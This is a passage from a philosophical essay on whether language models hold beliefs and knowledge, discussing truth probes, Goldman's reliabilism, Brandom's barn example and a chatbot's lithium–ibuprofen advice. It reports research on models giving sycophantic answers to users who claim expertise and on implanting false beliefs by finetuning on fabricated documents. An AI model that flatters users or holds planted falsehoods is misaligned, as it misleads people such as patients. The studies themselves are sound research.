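probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the list of activations for the statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels. If we picture each list of activations as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, w is a direction in that space. Researchers call it a truth direction, and true statements should lie further along it than false ones.

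Poulis and colleagues used 1,116 of the statements for training and kept 478 for testing. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, a measure called AUROC. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0. A high score on the 478 statements shows that the information is decodable. Researchers have to test the probe on a different kind of statement to find out whether it detects truth.

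### Where truth probes succeed and fail

The early probes did badly on such tests. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that could tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of their statements contained a negation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein report that when they added negated statements in an earlier paper, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the probes had found something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

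Poulis and colleagues explain this in more detail. Their probe for statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that responded only to whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that ignores negation accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the second direction accounted for more. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from probing the network before it had processed the word "not".

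Other failures remained in the later layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present in a different form. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the simple factual statements, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the original one. These results count against uniformity, though the harder statements were also longer, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters; larger ones may do better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that only some models have a consistent truth direction and that this is closely related to how capable they are.

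The best evidence for a general truth direction comes from a 70-billion-parameter model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on empirical statements such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" also worked on statements about Frodo and the Ring.

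The same probes almost entirely failed, scoring about 0.55, on answers that the model had changed to please someone. Ying and colleagues collected these answers by asking the model science and mathematics questions, then asking them again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a sycophantic lie. Similarly, a chatbot might warn a patient against ibuprofen, then drop the warning when he says he is a kidney specialist and thinks it is fine.

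Such a chatbot might have been persuaded rather than be lying. If so, a probe for its beliefs should not flag its reply as false. Probes trained on the sycophantic answers themselves could identify them almost perfectly, so the network does distinguish them from its other answers, but the difference could reflect deference to an expert as easily as lying.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it did well on everything, including the sycophantic answers. A general direction therefore exists, though a probe trained on a single subject usually misses it. To test whether a smaller model, Llama 8B, uses such a direction, they pushed its activations along each kind of direction while it chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Pushing along directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, but pushing along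 the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

The general direction may therefore be accurate and uniform but fail the condition of use. The evidence is not conclusive, because the effects were small and pushing every activation the same way is a crude substitute for changing one belief and seeing what follows. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the model's answers. If so, the model would track truth through separate directions, and the single scale would come from the probe.

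### Implanted beliefs

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately gave models false beliefs and checked how closely these resembled ordinary ones. The 24 falsehoods varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others concerned earlier events that could have happened but did not. The rest were subtle technical errors, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, or plain contradictions of basic knowledge, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

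They tried three ways of implanting a falsehood, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. First, they stated it in a persuasive prompt, the best of twenty written by another model. Second, they used a mechanistic editing method, which alters the weights that link a subject to a particular fact. Third, they used synthetic document finetuning. They had a model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented the falsehood as true, then trained the target model on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

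The researchers implanted the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F, where the usual figure is 350°F, and tested whether the model would use the claim as well as repeat it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the belief, they told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

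Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Models given a persuasive prompt applied the falsehoods in tasks about as readily as the finetuned models, but often gave them up under pressure. The finetuned models mostly kept the false beliefs, except for some of the most absurd claims, and often defended them with details from their training documents. In a test of six falsehoods on another model, longer reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens made little difference. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes models more inclined to accept claims in a prompt, but the resulting beliefs still resisted push-back less well than those from synthetic documents.

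Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and found that, for all but the most absurd claims, the probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, whether the falsehood was implanted by prompting or by finetuning. A standard probe can therefore give the same result for a belief that survives an argument and one that does not, so a positive result is weak evidence of belief.

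A stricter test did separate the methods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 that they had not implanted, and searched for any direction that would separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 of the claims and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but among those implanted by finetuning, they missed all that concerned events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that a probe identifies as false. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

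The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. If belief depends only on how a state functions, there may be no further fact about which law the model really believed. It treated different laws as true for different purposes, as people sometimes do.

These experiments also show that a model can hold a belief deeply without being entitled to it. A finetuned model that keeps its false claim through four rounds of good objections has a deep belief by Slocum and colleagues' measure. A scorekeeper of the kind Brandom describes would have stopped treating the model as entitled to the claim after the first objection it could not answer. A developer who wanted a chatbot to know about lithium would need its beliefs to withstand bad arguments and change in response to good ones, and a test of persistence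 alone cannot show that they do both.

### Representations that a model can put into words

A truth probe starts from labels that people have supplied. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, started instead from what a model is in a position to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the network's final layer, from which it predicts words, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

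J = average of (change in final-layer activations / change in activations at this layer)

The researchers used an averaged Jacobian matrix, J, to translate the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words that the model was disposed to say. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from a chance mention in one sentence. The J-space is their name for the states they can build from a few of the directions that correspond to words.

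In one test, a model had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-space at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" there, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such replacements made the expected new answer the model's top answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

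These words are a small part of what the model computes. When the researchers split a concept's activations into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, the inside part made up only 6 or 7% of the variation. Yet when they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category and name it, swapping the inside part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the outside part. These swaps show which part of the decodable information the model uses to answer, which probes alone cannot show.

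To answer a patient's question about Advil Cold and Flu, the model has to connect the product to ibuprofen, a hidden step like the one in the spider question. If it works the answer out, "ibuprofen" should appear in the J-space, and replacing it with the name of a painkiller the model considers safe should remove the warning. The original question, whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium, may need no such step. Gurnee and colleagues include simple factual recall among the tasks a model can do without the J-space.

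Researchers found that changing a piece of information inside a model affected some uses of it but not others. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

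It is hard to say which language the model believed it was reading. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use does not settle this, because each answer fits something the model was using. There is a similar split in people who can ride a bicycle but describe it wrongly, and we usually judge their belief by what they say and their skill by what they do. The status reading also gives a reason to favour the states a model can report, since only these can enter a conversation about reasons. The descriptive reading gives no obvious reason to prefer them over the states that kept the text in Spanish.

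The experiments do not identify beliefs. The J-space contains concepts such as "ibuprofen" rather than claims such as "ibuprofen raises lithium levels", so it shows what a model has in mind but not what the model takes to be true. When the model was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it had "orange" in its J-space, but this did not amount to believing anything about oranges.

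The company ran the experiments on its own models, so outside scrutiny matters. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, includes a replication by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the experiments, call the work a landmark. They also list ways the models differ from human minds, such as lacking an enduring memory of past events.

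### Truth as the standard for belief

According to Hofweber and colleagues, a state could represent the world accurately and guide what a model says without being a belief. They hold that each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness and that the standard for belief is truth. A cook who falsely believes he is head chef may gain confidence in the kitchen, but his belief is defective simply because it is false.

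Hofweber and colleagues hold that the standard for judging a state depends on what the state is supposed to do. Pretraining optimises a network only for prediction, so its states are supposed to help with prediction. If the training texts repeated a popular mistake about lithium, a state that encoded the mistake would be doing what it is supposed to do. They conclude that a model with only ordinary pretraining has no beliefs. They think this holds even if the model has built an accurate picture of the world, because an inaccurate picture that predicted the text better would have been just as useful.

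One can agree that beliefs are supposed to be true and still doubt the conclusion. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet a heart is supposed to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped animals survive and reproduce. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point when they say that humans track the truth in some areas although evolution selected them for fitness. Pretraining may likewise have kept some states because their accuracy helped the model predict pharmacology textbooks. Those states would then be supposed to be accurate, even though their accuracy served prediction. A false picture can also be useful, so pretraining does not favour truth everywhere, but it may still do so in some areas.

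Hofweber and colleagues allow that later training can supply the missing standard. If people rate a model's replies partly for truthfulness, and developers adjust the model to earn higher ratings, truth becomes part of what its states are supposed to achieve. A camera that feeds images to the model could have the same effect, and so could training texts chosen because they were true. Hofweber and colleagues see a problem with ratings, because people reward what they believe to be true. A rater who thought ibuprofen harmless would mark down the correct warning about taking it with lithium. Tasks in mathematics and programming avoid this problem when a computer can check the answers, but it cannot check most medical advice that way.

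Raters also reward other things, including agreement, so a chatbot that tells a patient what he wants to hear may be doing part of what its training rewarded. Ying and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, using probes trained on four of their five kinds of truth. The probes' score for detecting sycophantic answers fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. They suggest that this change may help to explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. The result makes it harder to assume that truth is the standard that governs a given answer, though it does not show that post-training fails to make truth a standard.

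If Hofweber and colleagues are right, nobody can establish that a state is a belief by examining activations alone. They say it matters whether developers chose the training texts because they were true or the texts merely happened to be true. Two companies could train identical networks on the same texts, which one company chose for their truth and the other picked up by chance. The first network might have beliefs and the second none, although they would answer every question about lithium the same way. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, either both networks would have beliefs or neither would, which seems more plausible if the purpose of attributing beliefs is to explain and predict what a system does.

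Anyone who accepts the argument about truth concedes something to the status reading. Calling a state a belief then means that it can succeed or fail by a standard, and a complete list of the state's effects would not include that standard. If the standard comes from the developers' aims, it also depends on people. But many things are subject to standards without being answerable for anything. A laboratory machine that reports the wrong lithium level is defective because its makers built it to report the right one, but nobody asks it to justify the reading or take it back. A chatbot's false state could be defective in the same way, even if only people at the company that sold the product owed the patient a correction.

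## Knowledge as reliable true belief

A machine that measures lithium levels accurately is useful even though it cannot defend its readings. Reliabilists think that a belief can likewise be knowledge even if the believer cannot defend it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives the simplest version of the view, on which a person knows that p if and only if she believes p, p is true, and a reliable process formed her belief. If belief is a state of the chatbot, as the descriptive reading says, whether it knows about lithium depends only on that state, how it arose, and what lithium does. Nobody has to hold the chatbot to its answer or be willing to vouch for it.

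Sellars used the thermometer to show what a merely reliable reporter lacks, but later philosophers used it as a model of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong (1973) compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. He held that a belief reached without inference is knowledge if it has properties that guarantee its truth through laws of nature. On Armstrong's account, the believer does not have to recognise her own authority, which Sellars had required.

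### Goldman's account of justified belief

The best-known version of reliabilism comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), which tries to say when a belief is justified without using words such as "reason", "evidence" or "know". Goldman accepted that "justified" is an evaluative word, and compared his project to utilitarianism, which says that an action is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. "Right" is also evaluative, but the condition mentions only happiness. Goldman could therefore agree with Sellars that calling a belief justified does more than describe it, and still hold that facts about the belief's origin settle whether it is justified.

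Goldman began with rival theories. One holds that a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it, but someone dazzled by the presidency might have been unable to doubt Richard Nixon's honesty during Watergate, whatever the evidence. Another holds that a belief is justified if holding it guarantees its truth. Goldman's counterexample is a man called Humperdink, who learns from a bogus logician that any "or" statement with at least forty parts is very probably true. Humperdink comes to believe such a statement without noticing that it follows from one of its parts, "I exist". He cannot believe it without existing, so his belief is bound to be true, but his reason for holding it is worthless.

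Both beliefs have bad causes. Goldman listed others, including wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and contrasted them with perception, memory and good reasoning. He concluded that the good causes are alike in mostly producing true beliefs. These causes need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

Even good reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman therefore requires that reasoning yield mostly true conclusions when its premises are true, and also that the premises themselves be justified. This makes a belief's justification depend on its whole history. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F could reason well from this belief to a bakery's budget, but its conclusion would not be justified, because the premise came from documents that the researchers had made up.

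This emphasis on history explains how someone can be justified in a belief without being able to say why. A pharmacist may have learned about lithium and ibuprofen from an excellent textbook, then forgotten the book and everything it said about kidneys. On Goldman's account, her belief can still be justified even if she cannot give a patient her reasons for it. A language model is in a similar position, since its weights retain much from its training texts but no orderly record of which text supplied what.

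### Animals that give no reasons

The forgetful pharmacist can still defend many of her other beliefs, but Hilary Kornblith's book *Knowledge and its Place in Nature* (2002) concerns animals that cannot defend any of theirs. *A Pluralist Account of Knowledge as a Natural Kind* summarises Kornblith's view that knowledge is a natural phenomenon and a natural kind, and that it requires reliably produced true belief. A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. Chemists discovered what water is by studying water, and analysing the word would not have told them. Kornblith thinks we should study knowledge in the same way, using cognitive ethology, which studies the minds of animals through their behaviour.

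Some plovers pretend to have a broken wing and lead a predator away from the nest. A biologist can explain what one plover does on one occasion by saying that the bird believes a fox is near and wants it to go elsewhere. A false belief would explain the behaviour just as well. But to explain why plovers as a species can protect their nests this way, the biologist has to add that their ways of detecting predators are usually accurate. Kornblith holds that the demands of an animal's environment set the standard for knowledge, and that knowledge belongs in science as a category because it helps explain how animals meet those demands.

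If he is right, Brandom and others who tie knowledge to social practices are mistaken. A plover can know where the fox is without ever having asked for a reason or given one. Brandom could reply that the plover, like his parrot, merely responds to its surroundings. But the parrot's squawk leads to nothing else, whereas the plover's information about the fox combines with information about her nest to guide where she runs. A reliabilist can add that exchanging reasons is valuable only when it makes people's beliefs more accurate. Astrologers can skillfully challenge and defend one another's forecasts and still know nothing about the future.

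The claim that knowledge is a natural kind is less secure than the claim that plovers have knowledge. A reviewer of *Knowledge and its Place in Nature* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, who shares Kornblith's general outlook, calls the natural-kind claim "deeply problematic". Water existed before anyone thought about it, but people may have invented the concept of knowledge to meet a need, such as picking out good informants. Even people's unreflective knowledge may depend on reasoning that animals without language cannot do. If so, the pharmacist's knowledge and the plover's would not belong to a single natural kind, and it would be unclear which of the two a chatbot resembles, since it uses language but did not evolve to survive anywhere. One can reject the natural-kind claim, however, and still think that the plover knows where the fox is.

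### The case for a model that knows

Goldman and Kornblith supply most of an argument that a language model could have knowledge:

1. A true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it.
2. A reliable process can produce beliefs in something that cannot justify any of them.
3. Language models can have beliefs.
4. Reliable processes produce some of their true beliefs.

It follows that a model could know that ibuprofen raises lithium levels without being able to justify this or anything else.

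Goldman raised a difficulty for the first premise. If a kindly demon arranged the world so that wishes usually came true, wishful thinking would be reliable, but most people would hesitate to call the resulting beliefs justified. He suggested that we might accept that they are justified, ignore environments that someone has manipulated, or count only processes that are reliable in the actual world, and he was unsure which reply was best. The premise also needs some condition to exclude beliefs that are true by luck, as Goldman recognised when he allowed that a justified true belief might fail to be knowledge for other reasons.

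The second premise depends more on Kornblith than on Goldman. The case of someone who has forgotten her evidence shows only that a person can know a particular thing without being able to defend it. The argument requires a believer that cannot defend any of its beliefs, and animals are the only ordinary examples.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because the evidence that models have belief-like states is mixed. The fourth seems easier to establish, since a pharmacist could check a chatbot's answers against a good reference work. But she would have to decide where the process begins and ends. Goldman counted only operations inside the believer's nervous system. If a product looks up lithium in a database of medicines, the lookup happens outside the model but inside the product, so the product might know about the interaction when the model does not.

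### Five definitions applied to language models

Computer scientists often say that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that the same model may give a different capital when the wording changes. They took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. Four of the five require the model to believe the claim, which means giving it high confidence compared with the alternatives.

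| Definition and associated philosopher | What a model needs in order to know p | What this means for the lithium answer |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true. The model believes p and everything that follows from it, and nothing it believes implies that p is false. | The model must also believe, for example, that at least one painkiller can raise lithium levels. |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model believes it, and investigators can find a justification for it. | Investigators must trace the answer to a training text that plainly states it, or to sound reasoning. |
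| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | The model's "knowledge bank" contains p. | Some component must store the interaction as something known. |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief. | The answer must not come from a guess or a tendency to please. |
| Predictive accuracy (Austin) | The model probably meets the first definition for p and for the relevant claims that follow from it. | The model must usually be right about relevant consequences, such as which products to avoid. |

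Fierro and colleagues illustrated the differences by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, about platypuses. According to its answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the first definition. When asked to explain step by step, it listed features that platypuses share with other mammals and noted that they lack some, so it meets the second. It also meets the fifth, because it is usually true that mammals do not lay eggs. Whether the model knows that platypuses are mammals therefore depends on the definition, even when everyone agrees about what its answers were.

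The first definition is very demanding, since no person believes everything that follows from her beliefs. The third is very easy to meet if the knowledge bank contains whatever the model says, and Fierro and colleagues recommend using the other definitions. The fourth would be hard to test because nobody has settled what intellectual virtue would be in a language model.

Goldman's reliabilism is not among the five, and the test Fierro and colleagues propose for intellectual virtue shows how far reliabilism differs from them. The test would trace an answer to training texts, then probe whether the model can distinguish reliable texts from unreliable ones. Goldman would require only that the model had learned from the texts in a reliable way. Requiring the model to recognise the texts' reliability as well brings back something like Sellars's second requirement.

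Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4% called themselves philosophers, 36.2% computer scientists, 2.3% both and 10.5% neither. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement. Philosophers agreed most often with the intellectual virtue definition (62%), and 57% of computer scientists also agreed with it. For justified true belief, 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists agreed. For simple true belief, 49% of philosophers disagreed while 52% of computer scientists agreed. Most respondents in both groups disagreed with the definition of knowledge as basic (84% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists). For predictive accuracy, 60% of philosophers and 36% of computer scientists disagreed.

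In the survey, 54% of philosophers said that language models do not know things now, and 11% said that they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people thought that models could know things in theory: 24% of philosophers said yes and 33% no, while 55% of computer scientists said yes and 21% no. Only 22% of the philosophers denied that non-human entities in general can know things, so many of those who doubted that models know things presumably accepted that animals can.

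The figures reflect what a small group thought in 2024 about the models of that time. Fierro and colleagues conclude that most scholars think language models could know in some sense, but more of the philosophers denied this than accepted it. The wording may also have affected the ratings. The survey did not mention that the first definition requires belief in every consequence, and it described predictive accuracy with the word "useful", which some respondents may have taken to mean that all knowledge must serve a practical goal.

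### Brandom's answer

Brandom accepts part of reliabilism. Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, quotes him as agreeing that a true belief produced by a reliable capacity can be genuine knowledge even when the believer has no justification to offer. One of Brandom's examples is a worker who sorts chicks by sex and, as philosophers tell the story, does it very accurately without being able to say how. Her reliability can entitle her to claim that a chick is male.

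Brandom denies that this removes reasons from the account. A farmer who relies on the worker infers from her word that the chick is male, and he must be willing to defend that inference. The reason belongs to the farmer, just as the reason for relying on a chatbot belongs to the pharmacist who does so because she has checked its record.

Brandom also argues that people like the chick-sorter must be exceptions. We can imagine a community whose members form beliefs only when they think they have reasons, but he finds it unclear whether we can imagine a community of believers who never have reasons to offer, even if most of what they say is true. If he is right, reliability could not replace reasons in general.

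Zalabardo thinks that this argument proves too little, because a person can offer a reason for a belief without offering a good one. In one of his examples, someone believes that the liquid in his neighbour's glass is water because he thinks she never drinks alcohol, but she drinks heavily and this is her first glass of water in years. His belief is true, but his reason does not justify it. Even if nearly all believers can give some reason, many may give bad ones, and reliability might still turn some of their beliefs into knowledge. A chatbot, for example, might correctly warn patients about ibuprofen but wrongly cite the liver when asked why. Because it does give a reason, its case could be common even if beliefs without any reasons are rare.

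A more basic reliabilist reply to Brandom is that the plover's way of detecting foxes was reliable before any biologist noticed it, and the chatbot's answers may be reliable before any pharmacist checks them. When the pharmacist calls the chatbot reliable, she makes an inference, but she may also be reporting something that was already true. To answer this, Brandom has to show that the facts alone do not settle whether a source is reliable, which he tries to do with an example about barns.

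### Barns and facades

The example comes from *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976). Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in good light and tells his son, "That's a barn." Most people would say he knows it is one. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across any of them, and he is looking at a real barn, but he would have said the same thing in front of a facade. Most people are then inclined to say he does not know it is a barn.

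His belief, his evidence and the barn are the same in both versions. Goldman explains the difference by saying that a person knows something only if he can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant one in which his belief would be false. There is always a possibility that Henry is looking at a facade, but the facades nearby make it relevant. If knowledge required ruling out every possibility, including deception by a demon, nobody would know anything about the world.

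Brandom extended the example. Barn Facade County contains one barn and 999 facades, while the other 99 counties in the state contain only barns. The rest of the country is like Barn Facade County, but across the world barns outnumber facades. To put figures on this, suppose that every county has a thousand buildings that are either barns or facades, and that the country has fifty states of a hundred counties each. If Henry calls every one a barn, he is right 0.1% of the time in the county, about 99% of the time in the state, about 2% of the time in the country and more than half the time across the world.

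A measure of reliability needs a reference class, the set of situations in which we count successes and failures. Drawing a larger circle on the map changes that set without changing Henry's eyesight or the barn. Brandom claims that nothing in the world makes one reference class the correct one. People choose a class according to what they want to explain or do. If so, whether Henry counts as reliable depends on the choice of class made by the person judging him, as well as on the facts about Henry.

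Goldman had already considered a similar idea. On one view, Henry's circumstances alone determine which alternatives are relevant. On another, this also depends on the person deciding whether to say that Henry knows, including what she has recently been thinking about. Goldman was attracted to the second view but remained officially neutral.

### A reference class for the lithium answer

A pharmacist testing the reliability of the chatbot's warning about ibuprofen could check how often the chatbot is correct on all questions, questions about medicines, questions about pairs of common drugs, or only this question in this exact wording. Its record may be good in one class and poor in another. The narrowest class is useless because, as Goldman observed in 1979, a process that occurs only once is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. If a program always picks the most probable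 token, it should give the same reply to the same text every time, so even a lucky guess would count as perfectly reliable.

Goldman suggested that a process should accept beliefs on any subject as input, to avoid classes that are too narrow. He wanted to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope says, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but would not justify anyone's beliefs. For a chatbot, this restriction would group the lithium answer with answers about chess openings and medieval bishops. That class is too broad, because a language model may be accurate about subjects its training texts covered well and poor at others.

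The way the network works might supply a better class of answers. Fierro and colleagues cite research that tries to separate the mechanism by which a model recalls a fact from the one by which it guesses. If the lithium answer came from recall, its class could be all the answers that the model recalls. This class suits the descriptive reading because it does not depend on what anyone wants from the chatbot. But investigators can describe the mechanism broadly, as recalling facts, or narrowly, as recalling drug interactions, so they would still have to choose between classes.

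Sulindac, the painkiller that NAMI suggests as an alternative to ibuprofen, could play the same role as a facade. Suppose a chatbot warns patients on lithium against every drug in this class. It is right about ibuprofen but would give the same warning about sulindac, so it cannot tell a painkiller that raises lithium levels from a similar one that does not. It might still have an excellent record on painkillers, because few patients ask about sulindac.

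For a patient, the most sensible reference class seems to be the questions she might as easily have asked about common painkillers and the products that contain them, in the words patients use. Errors on these questions, unlike errors about chess, could harm her. A class chosen for this reason reflects her interests, as Brandom would expect. But how likely she was to ask each question is a matter of fact, and a reliabilist can try to base the choice of class on that.

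### Whether the facts can fix the class

Zalabardo replies that we don't need to choose a boundary. Every facade counts against Henry's knowledge, in proportion to how likely he is to be standing in front of it. For simplicity, Zalabardo assumes that this likelihood depends only on distance, so a facade around the next bend creates a serious risk of error, while one in another galaxy creates almost none.

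His measure, sensitivity, is the probability that Henry would not believe that there is a barn in front of him if there were none. We can calculate it by dividing the places without barns into those with facades and those with nothing that looks like a barn:

sensitivity = pr(no belief | facade) × pr(facade | no barn) + pr(no belief | no facade, no barn) × pr(no facade | no barn)

Suppose that Henry recognizes a facade 2% of the time and avoids mistaking an empty field for a barn 99% of the time. If 80% of the barnless places he might be in, weighted by likelihood, have facades, his sensitivity is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.21. If only 1% have them, it is about 0.98. Because places are weighted by likelihood, nobody has to choose between counting those in the county and those in the whole country. The facades in Henry's own county count heavily because he is most likely to be near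 them, and Zalabardo expects them to keep Henry's sensitivity too low for knowledge whatever is outside the county.

Sensitivity also helps to rule out a chatbot that is right only because it warns against everything. Zalabardo compares how likely a subject is to believe a claim if it is true with how likely she is to believe it if it is false:

tracking ratio = pr(belief in p | p is true) / pr(belief in p | p is false)

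Let p be "The painkiller this patient is asking about can raise lithium levels". If the chatbot accepts p for every painkiller, it accepts p with probability 1 whether p is true or false, so the ratio is 1. Suppose instead that it accepts p for 95% of the questions in which p is true and 5% of those in which p is false, with each question weighted by how likely patients are to ask it. The ratio is then 19. Sulindac's weight would depend on how likely patients are to ask about it.

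This is a good reply to the barn case, but it depends on a disputed view of probability. Brandom says that an objective probability always needs a reference class, and the probability that Henry is standing in a certain place seems to need one too. Zalabardo holds that the laws of nature determine the probabilities, without anyone choosing a class. If they do not, we still have to choose a reference class when we calculate the weights.

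The reply is also harder to apply to the general claim that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels. Henry could easily have been somewhere without a barn, but ibuprofen's effect on the kidneys does not vary from one conversation to the next. If the laws of nature leave no chance that the claim is false, we cannot calculate what the chatbot would probably believe if it were false. The version about "this painkiller" avoids the problem by comparing ibuprofen with other drugs, but someone has to decide that those are the right comparison. The frequency of patients' questions can supply weights only after that decision is made. The facts also do not settle how high the ratio must be. Goldman thought that our ordinary idea of justification was vague about how much reliability it requires.

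Even if Zalabardo's reply succeeds, it concerns only what turns a true belief into knowledge. Brandom gives more weight to his separate argument that reliability cannot distinguish a believer from a measuring instrument, because only beliefs can serve as premises and conclusions in reasoning. Zalabardo disagrees but points out that someone could accept Brandom's account of belief and still explain knowledge by reliability. On that combined view, a pharmacist's checks could show that the chatbot knows about lithium only if the chatbot already counted as believing what it says.

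## Belief as what the best interpretation attributes

People predict one another's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. Interpretivists think that having beliefs is just being something whose behaviour can be predicted this way. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state the view roughly as follows: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

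Interpretivism has something in common with both readings. As on the descriptive reading, a chatbot's behavior settles whether it believes that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, and nobody has to hold it to the claim. But attributing the belief also involves reasons, because an interpreter can identify it only by asking what it would be rational to think and do.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical properties, as when we expect wood to splinter under a sharp blow. From the design stance, we rely on what it is built to do, so we expect a chainsaw to start when someone pulls the cord. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that people slip into this stance even with a chainsaw, saying that it "doesn't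 want to start" when they have no simpler explanation.

To use the intentional stance, we work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Suppose a woman on lithium has heard from her pharmacist that ibuprofen is risky for her, and is now reading the label on a box of Advil Cold and Flu, which lists ibuprofen. She ought to believe that the product is risky, and she presumably wants to stay well, so we can expect her to put the box back without knowing anything about her brain.

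Dennett thought that attributions of belief pick out real patterns. On his criterion, as Keeling and Street (2026) explain in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, a pattern exists in some data if and only if some description of the data is more efficient than a complete record of every detail. His example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A glider is a group of five switched-on cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that in 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its path, without calculating what any cell does in between.

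Beliefs are supposed to be real in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett as saying that whatever we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In *Large Language Models*, Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) draw a more cautious lesson from him. They say people attribute mental states because doing so is useful for prediction, and they ask when it would be reasonable to do the same for language models.

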